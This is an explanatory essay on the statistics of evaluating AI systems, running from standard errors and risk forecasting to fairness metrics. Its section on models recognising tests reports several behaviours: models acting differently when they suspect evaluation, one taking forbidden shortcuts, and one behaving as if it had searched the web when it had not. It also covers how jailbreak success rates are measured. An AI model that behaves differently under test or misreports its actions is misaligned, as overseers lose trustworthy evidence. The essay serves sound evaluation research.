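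For the fixed set of questions, uncertainty comes only from variation between runs. With *K* runs per question, the standard error is √(0.03/*K*/400). For the wider population of questions, the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so the standard error is √((0.06 + 0.03/*K*)/400).

| Runs per question | Standard error for these 400 questions | Standard error for questions like these |
|---|---|---|
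| 1 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.2 points |

Repeating the test forever would show exactly how well the assistant does on these 400 questions, but not how well it does on others. The fixed-set figure is the right one if the 400 are questions that the assistant must be able to answer, such as a list agreed with a supplier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the similar example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. The office needs the wider figure to predict how well the assistant will answer next month's claimants.

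Five runs of the same 400 questions do not give 2,000 independent answers. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too large for the fixed set and only about half of what it should be for the wider population. Marking 2,000 different questions once each would actually give a standard error of 0.7 points. The benefits office has plenty of new questions, so it should usually mark those instead of repeating old ones. Repeated runs are more useful when questions are scarce, or when the office wants to know how consistent the assistant is.

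Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies, to get more consistent answers, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. Lowering it changes the system under test and can replace variation between runs with variation between questions, which more runs can't remove. In Miller's example of a true/false test, a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

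Evaluations of agents may need more levels. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples of each instance. For the benefits office, a scenario might be appealing against a refusal, an instance one claimant's appeal, and a sample one attempt at handling that appeal. Separating these levels shows whether an agent performs inconsistently on the same job or just does worse on some jobs than others.

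### Mixed models

The standard errors above come from simple averages. Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that researchers in other fields have used for years. These models estimate how able each system is and how hard each question is at the same time. A simple one is

ln(*p_ij* / (1 − *p_ij*)) = *a_i* − *d_j*

where *p_ij* is the chance that system *i* answers question *j* correctly, *a_i* is the system's ability and *d_j* is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it gives each system its own fixed ability but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero.

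A system with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, a 77% chance at a difficulty of 1, and a 96% chance at a difficulty of −1. Its generalized accuracy is the average of these chances over the full distribution of question difficulty. If the standard deviation of difficulty is 1, the average is about 87%. This is below 90% because the system loses more on hard questions than it gains on easy ones.

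Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but generally with narrower intervals. NIST also points out that two language models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

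The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks had almost the same average score, about 83%, for different reasons. On word problems about tables, models answered each question fairly consistently but scored much higher on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, scores varied less between questions, but repeated answers to the same question were less consistent.

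The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The equation above assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that repeated runs are independent, and that a question that is hard for one system is equally hard for the rest. An assistant that is better than its rival on housing and worse on disability would violate the last assumption, though the office could add a term for topic. Evaluators can partly check these assumptions against the data. But if the office has never looked at claimants' questions, evaluators cannot use a statistical model to check whether the test questions resemble the ones claimants will ask.

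### Small samples and prior assumptions

Mixed models are less useful when a test has few questions. As Arawjo notes, Keller and colleagues acknowledge that very small benchmarks limit any frequentist method, meaning one that uses only the data and no prior beliefs about the answer. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian alternative from the UK AI Security Institute, designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

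HiBayES fits related models with more levels, such as runs within questions, questions within topics and topics within broader domains. Its main advantage for small samples is partial pooling, which uses data from other topics to help estimate each one. Suppose the office has ten answers about bereavement payments, three of which are wrong, and the error share on other topics is about 10%. If the spread between topics suggests giving that 10% as much weight as 20 answers, the estimate for bereavement is (3 + 2)/(10 + 20), or 17%, instead of 30%. With 60 errors in 200 answers, it would be 28%, because the topic's own data would count for much more.

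Before seeing the data, the evaluator has to choose a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible. With only ten answers, this choice can strongly affect the result. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' worked examples, the prior for how much domains differ has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about one percentage point at an error share of 10%. The example had thousands of answers, so the data easily outweighed the prior, but with ten bereavement answers the same prior could hide a serious problem. Luettgau and colleagues recommend choosing mild priors and checking what they imply before fitting the model.

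That example also shows that pooling can change the quantity being estimated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, while HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domain scores, at about 65%. Neither weighting is correct in general, although Luettgau and colleagues call the simple average an overestimate. The benefits office should weight topics by how often claimants ask about them.

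Results from agents can also depart from the distribution that an ordinary binomial model assumes. Luettgau and colleagues had four AI models attempt each GAIA task ten times. On most tasks, the models succeeded every time or failed every time, which is unlikely under that model. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between tasks, fitted the results better.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three others. When the amount of data changed, the estimated effect of extra reasoning by the AI models shifted a quarter as much under the hierarchical Bayesian model as under a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is encouraging, but a strong prior can also keep a wrong estimate stable.

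### Comparing two systems

Two versions of the assistant can have different error shares even when their intervals overlap. Suppose version A makes material errors on 40 of the 400 questions (10%) and version B on 28 (7%). If each version had answered a separate set of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points. The interval for B's advantage would run from −0.9 to 6.9 points, so the office couldn't tell whether B was better.

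Because both versions answered the same questions, the office can compare them question by question. Suppose both are wrong on 22 questions, only A on 18 and only B on 6. Questions that are hard for both no longer add noise to the comparison. The variance of the difference per question is 24/400 − 0.03², or 0.059, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The interval now runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points, so B is probably better.

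Repeated runs help more with this comparison than with a single score. If variation between runs contributes 0.03 for A and 0.02 for B, it accounts for most of the 0.059, and running each version five times would cut the standard error from 1.2 to 0.7 points. Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a typical unpaired comparison can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

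The office should decide how many questions it needs before it starts. Miller's formula, for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, amounts to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *δ*²

where *v* is the variance of the difference per question and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. Miller's example, with a variance of 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, needs about 970 questions. With a variance of 0.06, the benefits office would need about 520 to detect 3 points and 4,700 to detect 1 point. With only 400 questions, it had roughly a 70% chance of detecting B's advantage if the true difference was 3 points. If the questions came in groups, it would need to allow for the correlation between differences within a group as well.

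Testing many versions makes a false alarm more likely. If the office compares 20 new prompts with the current one and all are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, each interval must extend about 3.0 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. If B had been one of 20 candidates, the interval for its advantage would run from about −0.7 to 6.7 points, and the office could no longer be confident that B was better.

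Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when all the versions answer the same questions, because their results tend to rise and fall together. Arawjo recommends methods such as Romano–Wolf, which resamples the results to find how large the biggest difference would be by chance. Romano–Wolf needs at least 30 items to be stable. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction, since it estimates all the differences together and pulls extreme ones towards the average. That is reasonable if the prior is sensible and the model includes every version the office tried, not just the promising ones. Whichever method the office uses, luck probably raised the score of the winner of 20 comparisons a little, so the office should test that version again on new questions.

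### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists use an uncertainty budget to list the sources of uncertainty in a measurement, giving a figure for each where they can and describing the rest. The table gives a budget for the office's 10% error share, with the 400 questions in 80 groups and one run each. The figures for the grader and the wording are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Source | How the office could assess it | Standard error | Computed or described |
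|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Compare results between questions and between groups | 2.0 points | Computed, if the questions represent what claimants ask |
| Runs | Ask each question several times | 0.9 points | Computed |
| Grader | Have other specialists mark a random sample again | 1.0 points | Computed for net marking errors; a misreading that all the specialists share can only be described |
| Prompt wording | Rewrite the test questions in several styles, including the way claimants type | 0.9 points | Computed for the styles tried; described for others |
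| Model version | Record the version and the date | None | Described |

If the sources of uncertainty are independent, the office can combine them by squaring their standard errors, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. The combined standard error is about 2.6 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 5–15%, compared with 7–13% from the first calculation.

The row for the grader covers only a consistent tendency to miss errors or flag sound answers. Random mistakes by the specialists already add to the scatter of their verdicts, so including them in this row would count them twice. If an AI model does the marking, the office must first correct the error share, then use the standard error of the corrected figure. Arawjo found that statistical tests on uncorrected AI grades can produce false findings even when the grader agrees closely with people.

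The office gives no figure for the model version because an updated assistant is a different system. It could look at how much past updates changed the error share, but the next update might break something that no earlier one affected. The office can only name the version it tested and measure again after an update.

A budget also helps the office decide where to spend its time. Asking every question five times would reduce the total standard error only from 2.6 to about 2.5 points. Writing one question about each of 400 rules, instead of five about each of 80, would reduce it to about 2.0 without any extra marking.

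## Measuring risk and safety

A sample of 400 answers is enough to estimate an error rate of about 10%, but it will probably contain none of the answers that worry the benefits office most. For example, a claimant who has fled a violent partner might ask how to change the address on a claim, and the assistant might reply that the partner must confirm the new address. Such an answer could get someone hurt, but the assistant might give it only once in 50,000 questions, or might never have given it.

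Safety is hard to measure directly because it concerns harms like this, which are rare or have not happened yet. It also depends on the claimant's situation and the checks in place, not just the model. The same reply would only annoy a claimant who had parted from the partner on good terms, and a caseworker who phones before changing an address might prevent the harm.

Evaluators therefore try to measure risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss if severity has a unit, such as pounds, but not if it is a rating from 1 to 5. An error that costs £100 once in 1,000 answers and one that costs £10,000 once in 100,000 answers both have an expected loss of 10p per answer. The office may still worry more about the £10,000 errors, since few claimants could recover from one.

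Most methods inform only part of the risk.

| Method | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a random sample | How often harmful answers occur in ordinary use | Only what graders can judge from the answer |
| Forecasting rare behaviour | How likely harmful answers are among many more questions | Nothing beyond the definition of "harmful" |
| Adversarial testing | How often an attack works once somebody tries it | What kind of output an attacker can get |
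| Human uplift study | How much AI changes people's chance of completing a task | How far people get, but not the damage they would do |
| Counting accidents | How often harm happens | How bad it was |
| Quantitative risk model | An estimate that combines several sources | An estimate, often from experts |

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose specialists mark 3,000 of the assistant's answers and find no harmful ones. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of a clean test of *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the office can rule out any rate that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

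(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean answers the limit is 0.1%, or up to 50 harmful answers a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, or about six harmful answers a year, the office would need about 300,000 clean answers. That is six months of the assistant's output, and marking it at five minutes an answer would take 25,000 hours. An AI grader would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers, specialists would have to read 15,000 false alarms.

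A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the office would need about 474,000 answers to support the same claim. If the specialists notice only 80% of harmful answers, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean answers rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or about 62 harmful answers a month. The rule also assumes that the sample resembles what claimants ask, so 300,000 answers about payment dates would not show how the system handles questions about violent partners.

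### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A test that finds no harmful answers counts every answer as an equal success, although some questions probably came closer than others to producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this by estimating each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way to estimate this is to ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour appears. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions increases.

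Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore shrinks −ln *Q* by the same factor.

In an invented example with two points instead of ten, one question in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln *Q* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest of a month's 50,000 questions would have about a 1.4% chance of getting a harmful answer. The office could estimate this even if most of its test questions never produced a harmful answer.

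Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, because it means the office's 1.4% could really be 0.14% or 14%.

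The forecasts also assume that the test questions come from the same population as the later ones. This assumption would fail if attackers changed their approach after each refusal, or if a new benefit brought in new kinds of claimant. The test must also be large enough to show how the extreme values behave, and the same pattern must hold for larger numbers of queries. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries.

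Small risks add up over many questions. If an office's AI system answered 50,000 questions in a month, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer that month would be 39%.

Another approach makes harmful outputs more common during the test and then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, samples from that version, and weights each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's outputs are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimating probabilities of this size from 500 samples, whereas the rule of three would require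 30,000 samples with no harmful outputs just to show that the rate is no higher. But the method estimates the rate for one input at a time and requires access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require this access and uses it to estimate how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources.

A developer can replay real conversations to measure behaviour that is uncommon but not extremely rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of bad responses to forecast how often the new model would respond badly after release.

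Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed their main forecasts before looking at what happened in use. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption where rates had changed by at least half. The largest miss was for a model using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses but occurred at a rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

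The benefits office could replay its own logs in the same way before an update, but the rule of three would still apply. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### When attack success rates can't be compared

Ordinary conversations also reveal little about people who are trying to make a system misbehave. Adversarial testers take the role of these people, and many report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the system to comply. Whether a rate of 40% is worse than one of 5% depends on how many attempts the testers made.

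If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose one supplier tells the benefits office that attacks on its model succeed 5% of the time, and another gives a figure of 40%. If the first supplier allowed one attempt per request and the second allowed 50, attacks on the second model could be succeeding on only 1% of attempts, and it may well be the safer model.

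Published comparisons contain this mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study in which two attack methods had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method in effect got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second got one response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to testing a medicine by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who did not.

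They also repeated 160 unmodified requests 50 times each on an older Meta model, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate methods had reached 88% on that model with about the same number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable either, but much of the elaborate methods' success may have come from making many attempts.

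The formula above is not enough to convert one kind of rate to the other, because successes may be concentrated in a few requests. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 1% however many attempts testers make. Testers therefore need to record the result of every attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Using equal numbers of attempts helps meet the first condition. The second can fail because of errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. On one system, the judge recognises 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures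 as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other, it recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%, and the 14-point gap is due entirely to the judge's errors.

A measurement can also be invalid because of the requests it uses. The 160 "harmful" requests included questions about how adult websites charge their subscribers, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate the developer's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that helpfully answers the acceptable requests therefore looks unsafe.

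A single successful attack is still useful, because it proves that the failure is possible and lets the developer start fixing it. But even a valid success rate measures only how likely an attack is to succeed, and the office would need other evidence to estimate how many people will try.

### Whether AI makes people more capable

Human uplift studies measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do, since an attacker who gets a harmful answer may not be able to use it. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a control group without it, and give both groups the same task. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in unmeasured ways, so the difference in their results estimates the effect of access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that this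 effect can be zero or negative, although the word "uplift" suggests an improvement.

The method can measure benefits as well as dangers. Suppose the office asks 110 volunteers to complete a complicated claim, half of them with the assistant's help. Seventeen of the 55 with help succeed, as do 11 of the 55 without it. The estimated uplift is 11 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 27.

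This is a realistic size for such a study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Kelly and colleagues recommend a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%, and ask researchers to report effect sizes with intervals. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that AI helps students learn, but in a study of weapons, missing a real effect could be the worse mistake. The upper end of the interval therefore deserves at least as much attention there as the significance test.

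The practitioners described nine problems, several of which concern what an uplift study compares. A task has to be narrow enough to study, so it may cover only one route to a dangerous result, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. The control group also needs a realistic alternative, but many ordinary tools now contain AI. Uplift over an internet search can differ from uplift over having no tools.

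Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and skills differ. People who have never used a chatbot may gain little from one at first but much more after six months of practice. Participants also know whether they have access to AI, so their expectations may affect how they perform.

Other problems arise while the study is running. A provider may change the model without telling the researchers. One practitioner noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing many more requests. Members of the control group may also secretly use AI or pick up tips from people who have it, which lowers the measured uplift and, in a safety study, makes the model look less dangerous than it is. For example, if the true uplift is 15 points and a third of the control group gets the full benefit of AI by cheating, the study will measure only 10 points.

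Developers often leave out details of their studies for security or commercial reasons, so a reader may not know whether participants had a day or a week for the task. The results also become outdated quickly. A study shows what particular people could do with a particular model at one time, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know what people will be able to do over the next few years.

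The practitioners suggested remedies for many of these problems, including fixed model versions for the length of a study, training in AI use, locked-down laptops, and an amnesty that lets participants admit to cheating so that researchers can exclude their data. These seem practical, though keeping model versions fixed depends on AI companies cooperating, and Paskov and colleagues interviewed only one person who worked at such a company.

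NIST has drafted official guidance, numbered SP 2400-801, and is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. It announced the draft on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses as its term for AI in general, so the draft is not limited to systems that surpass people.

The word "uplift" also appears in descriptions of tests that involve no participants. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes uplift as the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows. The article covers DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's renamed AI centre and gave to about 30 models. The best models got roughly 67% right. These results show what help is available, but only a study with people can show whether a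 novice could use that help or could have found it in a library.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

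Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. Some models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the rest. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would understate its unsafe behaviour by 15 percentage points. But the model may have been more suspicious in episodes that were easier to handle safely. In one episode, it reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

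An experiment can help show whether one thing causes another. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and a single, obviously artificial task.

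Other models behave worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Their success rates rose substantially when they were told the test's correct purpose and fell when they were told a false one. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning that it would respect in real use.

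Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a model's measured rate of unsafe behaviour, so evaluators can't correct for it by adding a few points to every rate. They have to measure the effect for each model, and developers don't always publish enough for others to do so. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without this information readers can't tell whether the audit was slightly off or badly misleading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case,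 in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Even if a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, knowing about the test may still affect its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

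More realistic tests are probably the best remedy available. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use, on all three measures they tried. The benefits office's questions are already realistic because they come from claimants. Realistic tests are harder to build for dangerous requests, which are rare in ordinary logs, and for agents that change files or send messages, because the test has to imitate everything they interact with.

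### What driverless cars make easier

Makers of driverless cars can avoid much of this inference because crashes leave records, and the number of crashes per mile can be compared with that of human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Over that distance, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the company estimated human drivers would have had in the same areas.

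That comparison still depends on how the human rate is adjusted for minor crashes that drivers don't report, and it has to match city streets with city streets. Deaths are also too rare to compare quickly. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. Even 127 million miles without a death would not have been enough. If the software changes, the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence.

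The benefits office can borrow part of this method by having specialists mark a sample of human advisers' answers to the same kinds of question. If the assistant makes material errors in 2% of its answers, that figure is more informative when the office also knows that advisers make them in 4% of theirs. The office still can't count harms as easily as Waymo counts crashes.

### Turning test scores into expected harm

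Where nobody can count the harm, a quantitative risk model can estimate it by breaking the path from a test result to a loss into steps. For the benefits office, the model could be

expected monthly loss = answers × error share × share of errors that cause a loss × average loss

The office measures the number of answers and the error share. Suppose the error share is between 1.5% and 2.5%. The office asks experienced advisers about the other two factors, and they think that between 5% and 40% of material errors lead to a loss and that the average loss is between £50 and £500. If these are all 95% intervals, the factors are independent, and each is uncertain by a multiple rather than a fixed amount, the expected loss has a central estimate of about £22,000 a month, with an interval from about £4,500 to £104,000.

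The top of this range is 23 times the bottom, and it would still be 22 times the bottom if the office knew the error share exactly. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the advisers' estimates, so better testing would hardly narrow the range. The office would learn more by following up a few hundred wrong answers to see which ones cost claimants money.

Models of misuse have the same structure but weaker inputs. In 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models cover the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and AI models standing in for experts, estimated how these factors would change with scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. The scores are measured, but estimating a criminal's chance of success from them takes judgment, and there are few past cases to check that judgment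 against. Asking more experts doesn't help much if they all rely on the same reports.

This makes the absolute figures hard to trust, and a single number such as "£22,000 a month" is misleading without its range. Comparisons can be more reliable because shared uncertainties cancel out. If an update halves the assistant's error share and the remaining errors are as harmful on average as before, the expected loss also halves, whether it started at £4,500 or £104,000. The office would have to check how harmful the remaining errors are, since an update that removes only trivial errors would leave most of the loss.

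## Measuring fairness

Evaluators use fairness metrics to find out who bears a system's losses. An expected loss of £22,000 a month could mean that every claimant loses a little, or that most of the loss falls on the few who write to the assistant in a second language. Most fairness metrics compare a rate between groups, but they don't all compare the same rate, so a system can do well on one metric and badly on another.

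Suppose the benefits office also uses a program to find claims it has overpaid. Staff investigate each flagged claim and stop the payment until they finish, so a wrong flag can leave someone who owes nothing without money for weeks. To test the program, the office fully investigates 2,000 claims, half from claimants under 30 and half from older ones. The figures are invented.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
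|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 500 | 200 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Not overpaid but flagged | 100 | 40 |

### Four comparisons between groups

| Metric | Formula | Under 30 | 30 and over | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged / all claims | 50% | 20% | Groups should share benefits and burdens in proportion to their size |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged / not overpaid | 20% | 5% | People who owe nothing should face the same risk of a mistake |
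| False negative rate | missed / overpaid | 20% | 20% | The same, for people who were overpaid |
| Precision | correctly flagged / all flagged | 80% | 80% | A flag should mean the same thing whoever gets it |
| Calibration within groups | overpaid claims with score *s* / all claims with score *s* | should equal *s* | should equal *s* | A score should mean the same thing whoever gets it |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines error rate balance as equality of both error rates across groups. The overpayment program does not meet this standard, because younger claimants who owe nothing are four times as likely as older ones to have their payments stopped. Its precision is equal across the two groups, with four in five flags correct in each.

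People usually compare selection rates as a ratio, the lower divided by the higher, which here is 0.40. The ratio depends on which outcome they count. If the office instead compares the shares of claims it leaves alone, 50% and 80%, the ratio is 0.63. The difference can be large when one outcome is rare. An employer who accepts 99% of one group and 98% of another has an acceptance ratio of 0.99 but a rejection ratio of 0.50.

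Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for employment or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. They would also be an odd goal for the overpayment program, because the office would have to ignore overpayments in one group or investigate people without cause in the other.

Calibration concerns the probability scores behind the flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require scores to be calibrated within each group. Otherwise staff would have a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the claimant's age. A calibrated program can still have unequal precision. If every flagged claim has a score of 90% in one group and 60% in the other, precision is 90% for the first group and 60% for the second.

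### Comparing individuals

A program can treat some members of a group badly even when the group's figures look fine. For instance, the office could equalise selection rates by flagging older claimants at random. Individual fairness rules this out by requiring that similar people get similar treatment. One way to write this requirement is |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), where *f* is the program's score and *d* is the distance between two people, *x* and *y*.

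However, somebody has to choose *d*. Two claimants with the same yearly income look alike, but less so if one has a steady salary and the other earns it all in the summer. Jacobs and Wallach point out in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that people disagree about what makes two people similar, so a definition that assumes an agreed measure of similarity leaves the hardest part unresolved.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. It rests on the moral claim that group membership should not itself cause a worse outcome. Testers often approximate a change of group by altering only the person's name. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does this for AI agents that make decisions about people such as job applicants and borrowers, and counts how often the decision changes.

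If swapping the name on a claim flips the decision, the name alone changed it. A selection ratio can't show this, because it stays at 1 when ten flips favour each group. However, a program that never sees names may still flag most claims from a district where one group lives, and a name swap would not detect this. A stricter test would also account for how the person's address, schooling and work would have differed had they belonged to the other group, but this requires a causal model of people's lives, which nobody can fully check.

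### Why the metrics conflict

The overpayment program has equal precision and equal false negative rates for the two groups. Its false positive rates must therefore differ, because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of claims that are actually overpaid.

Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* claims. The program correctly flags *pN* × (1 − false negative rate) of them. The number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones times (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* claims that are not overpaid gives

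false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

If precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups, the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. At a base rate of 50%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, so the false positive rate is 20%. At a base rate of 20%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so the false positive rate is 5%. A program that flags any claims correctly can have equal precision, false negative rates and false positive rates across groups only if the base rates are equal or it never flags a claim wrongly.

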